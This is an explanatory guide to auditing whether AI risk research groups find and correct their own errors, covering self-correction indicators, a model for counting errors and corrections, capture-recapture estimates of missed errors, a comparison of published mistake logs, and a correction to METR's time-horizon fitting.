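# How to Judge Whether AI Risk Research Communities Correct Their Errors

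## What self-correction means and who the AI risk communities are

Self-correction in research means finding errors in one's own or one's field's claims, saying so publicly, and changing what depended on them. The AI risk communities are the non-profits, company safety teams, government institutes, academics and forum writers who publish on severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Self-correction matters as much in their work as in science generally. Much of that work appears on web forums, preprint servers and company websites and never reaches a journal, so readers cannot assume that an editor and referees have checked it.

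How a source treats its mistakes is easier to observe than whether its claims are true, though checking the claims directly would be best. Legislators and grant-makers usually can't rerun an experiment or rework a proof as a specialist can. Some claims can't be checked by almost anyone for now, because the AI model is inside a company or the claim concerns the 2030s. But a reader who knows no statistics can still see that a critic pointed out a wrong number in March, that the authors fixed it in May, and that their own summary still has the old figure in December.

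Inferring a source's reliability, meaning the share of its checkable claims that hold up, from its self-correction assumes that everyone who publishes much makes errors, so that sources differ largely in how long their errors survive. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), a paper about populations of AI research agents, starts from the similar premise that reliable collective results depend on a group's ability to find and fix errors, and that criticism helps only where institutions leave room for it and respond to it. The inference can fail, because a group can fix its typing errors within a day and never correct a mistaken central assumption. A source with no corrections may be unusually careful or may ignore its critics, and an outsider cannot tell which until someone counts the errors that critics have found.

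### Who corrects, and what needs correcting

Authors know best where their work is weak, but they seldom say so publicly. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021), by the psychologist Julia Rohrer and colleagues, collects 13 statements in which psychologists explain why they lost confidence in one of their own findings. A survey across disciplines in the same paper found that such doubts are surprisingly common and rarely enter the public record. AI safety has at least one clear case of authors publicly admitting problems in their work. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* (2026) recounts how Redwood Research, a non-profit, published a paper on adversarial training for high-stakes uses, and how its authors later conceded in a retrospective that parts of the write-up were misleading.

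When authors stay silent, correction falls to others in the community, including critics, replicators, and later researchers who encounter the problem. Their criticism has to identify the particular claim it disputes. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, a user reported in *zroe1's Shortform* that a well-received safety paper was "mostly false" and owed its good statistics to a very specific evaluation setup. A commenter objected that the post gave no examples. The finding may well be right, but readers can't stop relying on the paper if they don't know which one it is.

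What counts as correcting an error also depends on the kind of claim. In the simple case, a wrong fact, the author can issue a correction or a retraction. A correction is a public change to part of the work, leaving the rest in place. In a retraction, the author publicly states that readers should no longer rely on the work or its main claim.

Errors are harder to identify in forecasts. An event given a 70% chance may fail to happen even if the forecast was sound, and a forecaster who changes an estimate after new evidence is not necessarily admitting a mistake. Readers can identify errors only by checking many forecasts against what happened, which requires the original numbers to remain available.

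An argument fails at a premise or an inference, and often no measurement could settle the dispute, so correcting it means identifying the faulty step and saying which conclusions depended on it. A research agenda can be a mistake even if every paper in it is accurate, because the question was a poor one or the method will never scale. Correcting an agenda means moving people and money to other work. A possible example, mentioned in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, is that Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network. An outsider judging such a change would want to know whether the organisation gave its reasons, since agendas also change because of budgets and fashions.

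The last part of the definition, changing what depended on the error, is the easiest to neglect. *Is biomedical research self-correcting?* (2024) reports that retracted papers can remain highly cited long after they lose credibility, and that few of the citations criticize them.

### The case for observable indicators

Scientists often tell the public that science corrects itself. In the replication crisis, many published findings in psychology and other fields failed to hold up when researchers repeated the studies. The psychologists Vazire and Holcombe (2021) then asked how anyone could know whether a particular field corrects itself. They argue that outsiders should look for what they call observable self-correction indicators, which are verifiable signs of a field's commitment to self-correction. They judge that the usual assurances, journal peer review and institutional committees, have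 been inadequate.

Simine Vazire described her doubts about peer review in *Opening the Black Box of Peer Review* (2021), an essay she wrote after about ten years as a journal editor. Nothing guarantees that referees vet a paper thoroughly, and often nobody even checks whether the data and code reproduce its numbers. Obvious errors get through, an author's status sways reviewers, and some editors have altered reviews or changed referees' recommendations with little accountability. Journals mostly keep the process confidential, so researchers also struggle to measure how well it works. Aczel et al. (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, were still asking for more comprehensive and rigorous data. University misconduct panels are similarly hard to assess. They typically investigate their own employer's staff in confidence, so outsiders have little to go on besides the verdict.

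Vazire and Holcombe group their indicators into transparency and critical appraisal. Transparency means publishing the data, code and reasoning that others need to find errors. In a talk, *Towards a more self-correcting science*, Vazire described this as giving critics "all the ammunition they need". Critical appraisal means looking for errors in published claims. Reformers have concentrated on transparency, and Vazire and Holcombe think critical appraisal has received too little attention.

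Vazire's slides *Lessons from Psychology's Replication Crisis* cite a finding that one in eight articles in leading psychology journals contained a grossly inconsistent p-value, the figure that expresses statistical significance. Software can detect such errors by recomputing the p-value from the other statistics printed in the article. The evidence was therefore public, in some cases for decades, but the referees had missed it, which shows why appraisal is needed as well as transparency. Appraisal also provokes hostility that transparency mostly avoids. Vazire lists names that psychologists' critics have been called, including "methodological terrorists", and she wants fields to reward criticism where they now reward eminence.

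Vazire and Holcombe expect fields and subfields to differ, and they put the burden of proof on the field. They argue that a field without robust, verifiable mechanisms of both kinds does not deserve the credibility that people extend to science in general. By that standard, it makes little difference to the credibility of AI risk research whether it looks like a scientific paper or appears as a forum post without a journal's name. In both cases, a reader has to ask what others could check and whether anybody did.

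### Why correction does not happen by default

The Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis, in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012), had already attacked the idea that errors wash out with time. The credibility of a field can fall as well as rise, he argued, and people inside a failing field may not notice. Phrenologists, who read character from bumps on the skull, presumably felt quite secure. He classified claimed discoveries by whether they are true and by what happens when someone tries to repeat them:

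| | Replication gets it right | Replication gets it wrong | Nobody replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discovery is true** | Optimal | False non-replication | Unconfirmed genuine discovery |
| **Discovery is false** | Self-correcting | Perpetuated fallacy | Unchallenged fallacy |

Only one of the six cells describes self-correction in the ordinary sense. He estimates that only about 4% of psychology's claimed discoveries get a replication of any kind, so most of the field falls in the right-hand column, which covers discoveries without one.

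Ioannidis adapted a calculation by the psychologists Pashler and Harris to show how many unreplicated claims could be false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their studies detect a true effect 35% of the time. They will confirm 35 true hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold for significance, they will also "confirm" 45 of the 900 false ones. So 45 of the 80 findings, or 56%, will be false, even without fraud or sloppiness. Bias raises that share. These percentages do not apply to AI risk research, where many papers test no hypothesis in this statistical sense and nobody knows what share of the ideas are true. But there too, a genuine discovery and a fallacy look alike without replication.

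Ioannidis also listed impediments to correction, including unpublished null results, underpowered studies, editors and reviewers who dislike replications, and data that only the original team can access. His remarks on industry are the most relevant to AI companies. Corporate money does not necessarily lower the visible quality of research and may even raise it. The bias enters earlier, when a company picks questions that will give it the answers it wants, for instance by testing a new drug against a weak competitor, so a reader who checks the study's methods may find no flaws.

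*Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) makes the obvious reply that science works. It grants that bad practices need remedies but insists that progress is rapid all the same. Ioannidis had called the argument from progress very weak. He wrote that progress may be slower than it could be, and that its causes may lie outside the research credited with it. The number of correct results can also grow while their proportion falls, so both positions can be true. Someone looking back over fifty years of medicine can be content that the good results prevailed, but someone who must decide this month whether to act on a claim about AI needs to know what proportion of results are correct. On that question, Ioannidis has the better argument.

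### Who publishes where, and who checks

The non-profits include Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI models can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety teams. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, and universities have groups such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The field is small, and critics call it insular. People and projects move between these groups. For example, METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US centre.

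The main reason its members give for avoiding journals is that publication is slow. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to a three-year delay elsewhere. Researchers outside academia have given the Montreal professor David Krueger less flattering reasons. They say that the people they want to talk to already work with them, that they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that nobody wants to write them.

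Anyone with an account can publish on LessWrong, and any checking happens afterwards, in comments and votes. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective, but it screens people instead of papers. New members must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Preprint servers such as arXiv screen submissions but do not peer-review them. Authors can post a revised version at any time but are not required to.

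Companies review their papers before release, but a former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that the comments came from an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff and mostly concerned how a paper would look. He said the process shaped which projects people were willing to start. This is one anonymous account, but it matches what Ioannidis described in industry-funded medicine, where bias enters through the choice of research question. Companies also publish their own system cards, which are reports released alongside new models, and non-profit and government institutes publish their own reports. In each case, the publisher decides who sees a draft and whether to print any objections.

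Some work does appear at machine-learning conferences and workshops and in journals. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of a planned journal for alignment research, argue in *An Alignment Journal* that these venues leave large gaps, partly because they lack suitable reviewers for some kinds of work. In a follow-up post on the journal's features and policies, they fault conferences for rushed and weakly motivated reviewing, workshops for poor filtering, and traditional journals for slowness and unfamiliarity with the subject. They also criticize forums and preprints, where a few papers get deep scrutiny but less popular ones often get no expert review. The editors planned to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper and to publish a reviewer's summary of strengths and caveats beside each accepted article. They have an interest in promoting their journal, but researchers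 with no stake in it make the same complaints.

People disagree about whether popularity is a good enough filter. In the discussion of *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, one commenter suggested that important findings attract scrutiny on their own, citing METR's chart of time horizons, which measure AI ability by how long humans take to do the tasks a model can complete. Another commenter guessed that companies replicate a safety technique privately before they adopt it. The post's author replied that many influential papers are not quite famous enough to draw critics, that other work builds on them in the meantime, and that private replications don't help anyone outside the company. The reply is fairly persuasive, but the author offered only the Redwood paper as an example and was seeking funds for a replication team.

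### What is missing, what is unusual, and the five markers

A marker is a publicly checkable sign of whether self-correction is taking place. Ordinary science has several markers that AI risk research mostly lacks. A journal can attach a correction or retraction notice to a paper even if the author objects, whereas a forum post or company report usually changes only if its publisher agrees. Psychology and medicine have organised replication projects. In AI safety, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* found no systematic effort to verify empirical papers as of January 2026, although a fellowship for replicating them was running by that summer. Other fields have also begun to recruit people to look for errors. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* describes ERROR, a project that searches published papers for mistakes and is modelled on software companies' bug bounties.

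The AI risk communities have some habits that are rare elsewhere. Some writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum state their cruxes, the points their conclusion depends on, and say what would change their minds. They do this often enough that David Reinstein of the review organisation The Unjournal has built a prototype tool for collecting such statements. Critics can answer a post on the same page within hours, and dated forecasts with explicit probabilities are common. The informal formats also have an advantage if Rohrer (2021) is right that the static journal article may be at odds with self-correction and that science needs documents with version control. A preprint server keeps every version, but a web page that its owner can edit without trace is worse than a journal article in this respect, because an edit can remove both an error and the evidence of it.

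Five markers are especially useful for judging these communities. The first is a mistake log, a standing public page on which a person or organisation lists its own errors. The second is withdrawn claims, whether corrected or retracted, which show how authors handle a particular error. Their latency, the time between the publication of an error and its public correction, shows how fast authors act. The third is scored forecasts, dated predictions that someone later compares with the outcome under a stated rule. A set of them shows calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The fourth is outside reviews of research agendas, including red-team reviews, which an organisation commissions to find the weaknesses of a plan. The fifth is replies to critics, which range from a comment under a post to an adversarial collaboration, in which people who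 disagree choose a test of their dispute and carry it out together.

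## How to set up a fair count of errors and corrections

The easiest way to compare two research groups is to count the corrections that each has published. The result is hard to interpret, because four quantities go into it. A group makes some number of claims, N, and a share of them, e, is wrong. Someone detects a share d of those errors, and the group then discloses a share p of the detected ones. A reader sees only the product:

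published corrections = N × e × d × p

Two invented groups show what can happen.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims (N) | 200 | 200 |
| Share wrong (e) | 10%, so 20 errors | 25%, so 50 errors |
| Share of errors detected (d) | 60%, so 12 | 20%, so 10 |
| Share of those disclosed (p) | 80% | 30% |
| **Published corrections** | **about 10** | **3** |
| **Errors left standing** | **about 10** | **47** |

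Nearly a quarter of Group B's claims are wrong and uncorrected, compared with about 5% of Group A's, but a reader who takes corrections as a sign of carelessness will still prefer Group B. Assuming that more corrections are better is also a mistake. A very careful Group C might get only 4 of its 200 claims wrong and correct 3 of them, so it would publish the same number of corrections as Group B.

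To tell Group B from Group C, someone has to look for the errors independently. Even then, an outsider can seldom separate d from p, because an error that a group found and kept quiet looks the same as one that nobody noticed. The outsider can measure the two together as the share of all errors that the group has publicly corrected, which is 48% for Group A and 6% for Group B. An outsider can observe disclosure separately when a critic has publicly pointed out an error, because the group then presumably knows about it.

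### The nursing teams that recorded more errors

Hospital researchers have also met this problem. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, expected nursing teams with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer medication errors. Her 1996 study found the opposite, according to Psych Safety's summary, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. The study covered eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days across the units. Separately, 159 of 289 staff answered a survey about their unit. Staff in units with higher error rates tended to give higher ratings to their nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 0.74) and their unit's performance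 (0.76).

Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report mistakes. Another researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed the units and ranked them by openness. The ranking matched the order of the error rates, with one unit out of place. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with good coaching at 0.79, but for errors that chart review had also found, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Differences in reporting would produce that pattern. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and that one nurse felt "like a two-year-old who had been bad" after a mistake. Managers in the open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

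With only eight units, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from just above zero to about 0.95. The study does show that a recorded error rate can rise with the quality of a team. It does not show that the open units were safer, because, as Edmondson acknowledged, her data could not separate actual errors from detected ones.

Larger studies make the count look even less informative. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed reports from 148 English hospital trusts and found essentially no correlation between reporting rates and mortality (−0.01). Reporting rates were somewhat higher where staff said their trust encouraged reporting and somewhat lower where staff said it punished people. The researchers advised against using reporting rates to judge safety. They also cited an earlier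 check of case notes, which found that the national reporting system had captured only 5% of the errors that harmed patients.

Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Safety Organizing Scale*, found a relationship opposite in sign to Edmondson's in 94 nursing units. Units whose nurses habitually discussed mistakes and watched for trouble reported fewer medication errors over the following six months. In the same statistical model, though, greater trust in the manager was associated with more reported errors. A plausible reading is that good habits lower e while trust raises p. If so, two good qualities push the count in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the count alone which is at work.

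### The audit, in order

**An auditor should choose the sample of claims before looking for corrections.** Starting from corrections turns up only errors that somebody has already caught. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *To Err Is Human*, where they used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. They drew 2,500 papers at random from two conferences and a journal, spread evenly over the years, regardless of whether a paper had been a conference highlight.

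The auditor can list everything an AI risk group published in a given period, including reports, preprints and forum posts. The period should have ended at least a year ago, so that errors have had time to surface. Deleted pages belong on the list too, and web archives often have copies. The auditor then draws documents at random and takes claims from set places, for instance every factual claim in the summary and ten more from the body. The wording should come from the earliest available version, in case someone has since edited the page. An auditor needs roughly 100 claims from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as large as that between Groups A and B.

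**Defining an error.** Bianchi and colleagues counted only mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong calculations, invalid derivations and mismatches between a claim and the reported results. They excluded typos and judgements of novelty and importance. Much AI risk research contains few equations, and for that work the categories in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) are a useful supplement. For that study, researchers inserted errors into manuscripts. Some errors made a number in the abstract contradict the results. Others strengthened a claim beyond the evidence, for example by changing "performs comparably" to "consistently surpasses" in a comparison with earlier methods. Others reversed a conclusion that the rest of the paper supported.

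The definition of an error also needs a rule about time. If a report stated in 2024 that no model could do a certain task, and a model first did it in 2026, the statement is out of date but was not an error. Auditors should check whether a claim was wrong when the group published it, record separately whether the group still presents it as current, and score forecasts under their own rules.

**Each error should be graded for severity.** Bianchi and colleagues called a mistake substantive if it could change a result, change how the findings are interpreted, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. Their AI checker and human reviewers applied even this simple division differently. Of 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker graded 76 as substantive and the reviewers 86, with 62 in common, so they disagreed about 38 of the 100 mistakes that at least one side considered substantive.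 Two people should therefore grade each error separately, before either knows whether the group corrected it. It helps to add a third grade, central, for errors that invalidate a document's main conclusion.

The auditor then looks for corrections. For each error, the auditor records who found it, how long the correction took, how visible the correction is, and whether the group changed the claims that depended on the error. These records can go on the same sheet as the errors. The entries on the right are invented.

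| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim, place and date | "The model completed 62% of the tasks"; summary of an evaluation report, 3 March 2025 |
| What would show it wrong | The report's own results table |
| Error and type | The table gives 52%; contradictory number |
| Severity, from two graders | Substantive; substantive |
| Who found it, and when | An outside reader, in a comment, 20 March 2025 |
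| Correction and latency | 2 May 2025; 60 days after publication, 43 after the comment |
| Visibility | Corrected figure in the summary, with a dated note beside it |
| Dependent claims | A later policy brief still gives 62% |

The author, a colleague, an outside critic or the auditor may find an error. If only the auditor noticed it, it counts as undetected until then. The auditor can then report it to the group and wait, say, two months for a response. This measures disclosure fairly directly but overstates it, because the group knows that someone is watching. The response belongs in a separate column from the group's unprompted corrections.

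Average latency is misleading when it covers only corrected errors. A group that fixes two errors within a week and leaves eight alone has an average latency of under a week, which makes it look prompt. Reporting that it corrected 2 of 10 errors within a year avoids this problem. Visibility depends on what readers see when they open the original document. Almost nobody who relied on the claim will see a note on a separate page that the document never links to.

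### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The auditor will miss errors too, so e will come out too low without some allowance for them. A second checker makes an estimate possible. Suppose two people check the same claims without consulting each other. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 9, with 6 in common. The second checker has caught 6 of the first one's 12, which suggests a catch rate of about half. If 9 errors are about half of the total, the total is about 18:

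12 × 9 / 6 = 18

Together the two checkers have found 12 + 9 − 6 = 15 different errors, so about 3 remain. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives an equivalent shortcut for the missed errors, which multiplies the number only the first checker found by the number only the second found, then divides by the number both found: 6 × 3 / 6 = 3.

The mathematician George Pólya proposed this formula for proofreaders in the 1970s, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) explains the reasoning. If the true total is T and the two checkers catch shares r and s of it, they find rT and sT errors. If they work independently, about rsT errors will appear on both lists. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives about T. Klazar proved that the estimate becomes accurate as the number of errors grows, but the proof doesn't guarantee accuracy for a total as small as 18.

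Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations, and epidemiologists use it to estimate unreported cases of disease. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version adjusted for small numbers, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. For the two checkers, it gives 13 × 10 / 7 − 1, or 17.6 errors in total. The usual 95% interval reaches about 22, so the checkers may have missed anywhere from zero to seven errors.

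The hepatitis study also lists the conditions for the method. In an audit, both checkers must work on the same fixed set of claims, someone must be able to tell when both have found the same error, the checkers must work independently, and every error must be equally easy to find. An auditor can arrange the first two. Keeping the checkers apart doesn't guarantee the third, because they can still think alike, and the fourth almost never holds.

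#### Why shared blind spots lower the estimate

Suppose the documents contain 30 errors, but neither checker could have noticed 12 of them because both accept the same doubtful premise. If they again find 12 and 9 of the other 18, with 6 in common, the formula again gives a total of 18. It extrapolates from the overlap, so it covers only errors that at least one of these checkers had some chance of finding.

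A milder version occurs when some errors are easier to spot than others, as Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm* notes about Pólya's formula. Both checkers find the easy ones, so the overlap grows. If they have 8 errors in common instead of 6, the estimate of the total falls to 12 × 9 / 8 = 13.5. They have already found 13 between them, so they would conclude that almost no errors were left.

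Two checkers in a field as small as AI risk research may well have had the same mentors and read the same forum, so they may overlook the same errors. AI models used as checkers share blind spots too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI systems available in the first half of 2026. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something whose absence a careful reviewer should have noticed, such as a statement that the paper reported all its measures.

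*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine somewhat older models on judging how pairs of sentences relate. The models were wrong on the same items so often that together they gave about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and with independent judges that would have happened on fewer than one. Litvak's results are more encouraging about combining models, partly because an error counted as found if a single system caught it, whereas Kohli's panel decided by majority vote. In an audit, it makes sense to pool the errors that several models find, but not to treat agreement between models as confirmation. Using more accurate models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

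The obvious remedy is to use checkers with different backgrounds. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), human experts appraising cancer papers generally named different limitations, while AI models tended to name similar ones. An audit of an AI risk group might pair a specialist who sympathises with its views with one who doesn't, and use AI models as a further source. More checkers also help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because with only two, the auditor can't test whether they are independent. If two sources clearly depend on each other, the auditor can merge them. In *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, researchers did this with official death records before comparing them with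 church records.

Planting known errors in papers is another way to measure how many errors a checker misses. Bianchi and colleagues inserted 90 mistakes into copies of their own papers, and their AI checker found 60% of them. If a checker with that detection rate finds 12 genuine errors, the total is probably closer to 20. This estimate doesn't need a second checker, but it assumes that planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones, and Litvak warns that nobody knows how closely the two match.

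False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. When a checker flags a correct claim as wrong, the flag adds to that checker's total but seldom to the overlap. Suppose that three of the first checker's 12 finds and one of the second's 9 were false, all outside the overlap. The true figures would be 9 and 8 with 6 in common, and the estimate would drop from 18 to 12. False alarms are common enough to matter. Human reviewers rejected 53 of the 316 mistakes flagged by Bianchi and colleagues' checker. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, therefore ran AI reviewers on clean copies of papers as well as on copies with planted errors. Auditors should confirm every find before applying the formula.

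### How the count goes wrong

Choosing famous cases is the most common mistake, and is hard to notice because famous cases have the best documentation. They are famous because somebody detected the error, so a sample of them shows only how a group handles errors it can no longer ignore. Group A corrected 80% of its detected errors but only 48% of all its errors. For Group B, the figures were 30% and 6%. An audit of famous cases would therefore overstate both groups' correction rates, and Group B's by a larger factor.

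An overall correction rate can mostly reflect trivial errors, because minor mistakes usually outnumber serious ones. In Bianchi and colleagues' sample, human reviewers graded 177 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as minor, even though every paper had been flagged at least once for something substantive. A group that fixes 45 minor errors and ignores five serious ones has a correction rate of 90%. The auditor should report a separate correction rate for each grade of severity and not average them.

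Once a group knows that readers count corrections, it can also produce them for show. It can publicize its corrections of typing errors, or describe an ordinary change of opinion as the correction of a mistake. Choosing the sample of claims in advance gives some protection, because only corrections of errors in those claims count. The auditor can also check whether a correction weakened a conclusion the group had been promoting and led it to revise later documents. Such a correction is much harder to stage than a longer list of misprints.

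A group that makes many vague claims, such as "AI may have serious effects on employment", will have a low error rate because nobody can ever show that such claims are wrong. Suppose that 150 of a group's 200 claims are of this kind and that the auditor finds 5 errors in the rest. The error rate is 2.5% of all claims but 10% of those that anyone could check. The record sheet therefore has a field for what would show a claim wrong, which two people should fill in separately before the checking begins. If they can't think of anything, or their answers are incompatible, the auditor records the claim as uncheckable. The claim stays in the sample, and the auditor reports the share of uncheckable claims next to the error rate.

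## How to find and grade mistake logs, corrections and withdrawn claims

A mistake log saves an auditor work because the author has gathered errors in one place and often explained them. But the author also decided what to leave out, so a log can't replace a sample of claims chosen in advance. Most logs are in a website's "About" section under a title such as "Mistakes", and a web archive will show whether entries have since been removed. The auditor can start by recording which errors the log is meant to include, how many entries it has, how serious they are, and the date of the latest one. The auditor can then check whether the log includes an error known from another source.

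### Five mistake logs compared

The usual model is the log of GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends health charities. GiveWell tries to list preventable mistakes that may have affected its decisions and led it to change something, especially those that might make donors reconsider. It leaves out missteps that mainly reduced its productivity or growth. In November 2025 the log had 43 entries, 11 of them classed as major issues. Some entries are serious, such as the one about 2007, when GiveWell's founders sought publicity by commenting on blogs without adequately disclosing who they were, and in a few cases deliberately hid it. Others are analytical, such as the spreadsheet errors that led to extra funding for one charity in 2018.

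GiveWell also returns to old entries, so a reader can follow a single failing over seven years. In 2018 it admitted that it had kept most of its recent reviews of aid programmes private, and planned to make progress on this in 2020. In 2023 it acknowledged that it had posted no update in 2020. In November 2025 it reported that 22 grant pages were still unpublished more than three months after it had approved the grants.

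Earlier versions of GiveWell's log are still online. The December 2024 version has the same 43 entries, so the 2025 update added follow-ups but no new mistakes. Even a conscientious log can omit errors, though, and GiveWell made at least one between the two versions that has no entry, perhaps because it affected no decision. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025), which assesses two past grants, was published on 9 July 2025. Twelve days later, GiveWell discovered an error in the estimated impact of one grant. It then rechecked its assessments of both and put a notice of the corrections at the top of the page.

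The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs a forum and conferences where people discuss much AI risk research. CEA's *Mistakes we've made* has about 30 entries, mostly on mistakes that affected people outside the organisation. They include dishonest emails to sell conference tickets, breaches of confidentiality, and an inadequate response to concerns about one man's behaviour towards women. One entry bears on AI risk. It covers a handbook CEA published in 2018, which was supposed to represent the whole effective altruism movement but gave far more attention to AI than to any other cause. CEA also lists promises it broke, including a promise to publish a review of one of its fellowships. The latest date on the log is January 2024, and CEA now says on the page that it no longer actively maintains it.

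The Sentience Institute, which studies animal farming and attitudes to the moral standing of AIs, keeps a log of its mistakes and names GiveWell's log as one of its models. The institute's log lists 30 mistakes from 2017 to 2022 and omits a few to protect privacy. Most are operational and minor, such as a poorly chosen title for a talk. One entry concerns the institute's first published estimates of farmed animal numbers, which used too low a count of laying hens, swapped two variables for fish, and used a sales figure for chickens where an inventory figure belonged. Another concerns a 2021 survey on AI. The staff registered their predictions of the answers in advance, but they had changed the wording of four questions after making the predictions. The log is candid, but most of its entries are little help in judging whether the institute's findings are correct.

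Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger whom many people in the AI risk communities read, keeps a log that is almost entirely about claims. Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes* had 57 numbered entries in November 2025, going back to 2013. Alexander lists a mistake only if he was fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post and someone convinced him of it. The entries are specific. In one, he admits that he dismissed an ivermectin trial for failing to report its main outcome, although the trial had reported it and the result was significant. In the four oldest entries, he also stated whether the mistake reversed, weakened, strengthened or did not change his conclusion. Auditors need this information, but he later gave it less regularly. The total of 57 slightly overstates the number of errors, because entry 7 is a joke about a gap in the numbering and he later decided that the statement he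 had retracted in entry 47 was right.

Alexander's rule excludes failed predictions from his log, and in AI risk research those are much of what a reader wants to know about. Under this rule, a writer could announce every year that some capability was decades away, be wrong every time, and never have to log a mistake. Readers also can't judge overconfidence from such a log, because that takes a full list of predictions, including the ones that came true. Alexander does grade predictions in separate posts, and entry 35 corrects one of those gradings. But he doesn't apply the exclusion strictly. Entry 54 concerns a drug that he had given a 60% chance of working against COVID, and later studies found that it did not work. A reader who finds no entry for a failed forecast therefore can't tell whether Alexander left it out under the rule or never acknowledged the failure.

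Few of his entries concern AI. In the most relevant one, from October 2022, he retracted his claim to have won a three-year bet about AI-generated images within three months. A larger survey had found that too few of the images matched their prompts. He added ten entries in 2022 and five in 2023, but none in the nearly two years that followed, during which he helped write the AI 2027 forecast. He probably still made mistakes in that period but stopped logging them.

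Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, modelled his log on Alexander's but includes failed predictions. It has three entries. Two concern his research and are discussed again below. The third explains why he once gave Kamala Harris an 80% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. A failed 80% forecast isn't necessarily a mistake, but Turner identifies faults in his reasoning. He relied too heavily on one surprising poll, and he read media that portrayed Donald Trump's campaign as weak. He had also assumed that high turnout helps Democrats, which he found was false when he looked for a source to cite in the log.

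| Log | Rule of inclusion | Entries | Among the most serious | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | Preventable, may have affected decisions, led to changes | 43 | Founders hid their identities | November 2025 |
| CEA | Mostly mistakes that affected outsiders | About 30 | Poor handling of concerns about a man's behaviour | January 2024 |
| Sentience Institute | Broad, with a few private matters left out | 30 | Wrong figures in published estimates | 2022 |
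| Astral Codex Ten | Wrong about a major part of a post; no failed predictions | 57 | Main conclusions reversed | December 2023 |
| TurnTrout | Significant errors, including predictions | 3 | Years of theory rested on a doubtful assumption | January 2025 |

The three organisations list many failures of management and communication, while the two individuals mostly list wrong claims. The individuals' logs are more useful for estimating reliability, even though they are less formal.

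Few organisations that work mainly on AI risk seem to keep mistake logs. As of 5 December 2026, METR's nearest equivalent was the list of updates on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Of the 17 updates listed up to May 2026, one is a correction and most of the others add new models. METR's *Notes*, an index of its less polished research, ran to mid-November 2026 and doesn't collect errors either. No mistake log by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Redwood Research or Britain's AI Security Institute was well known as of 5 December, although an unpublicised page would be easy to miss. For most of the field, an auditor has to trace corrections one at a time.

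### The mistake in METR's time horizons

METR's one listed correction is a good case to trace, because METR explained the mathematics. To calculate time horizons, METR uses about 230 tasks, with an estimate of how long a skilled human needs for each. It runs an AI model on them several times and fits a curve to the results. As Alexander Barry explained in a March 2026 note for METR, the curve gives the probability p that the model completes a task of length t:

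p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR's method was supposed to find the h and β that made the observed successes and failures most likely. Until 3 March 2026, its calculation also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β. Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it to stop a model from fitting noise. Barry saw no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero here. The penalty did that to every slope, so the fitted curves were slightly flatter than the data supported.

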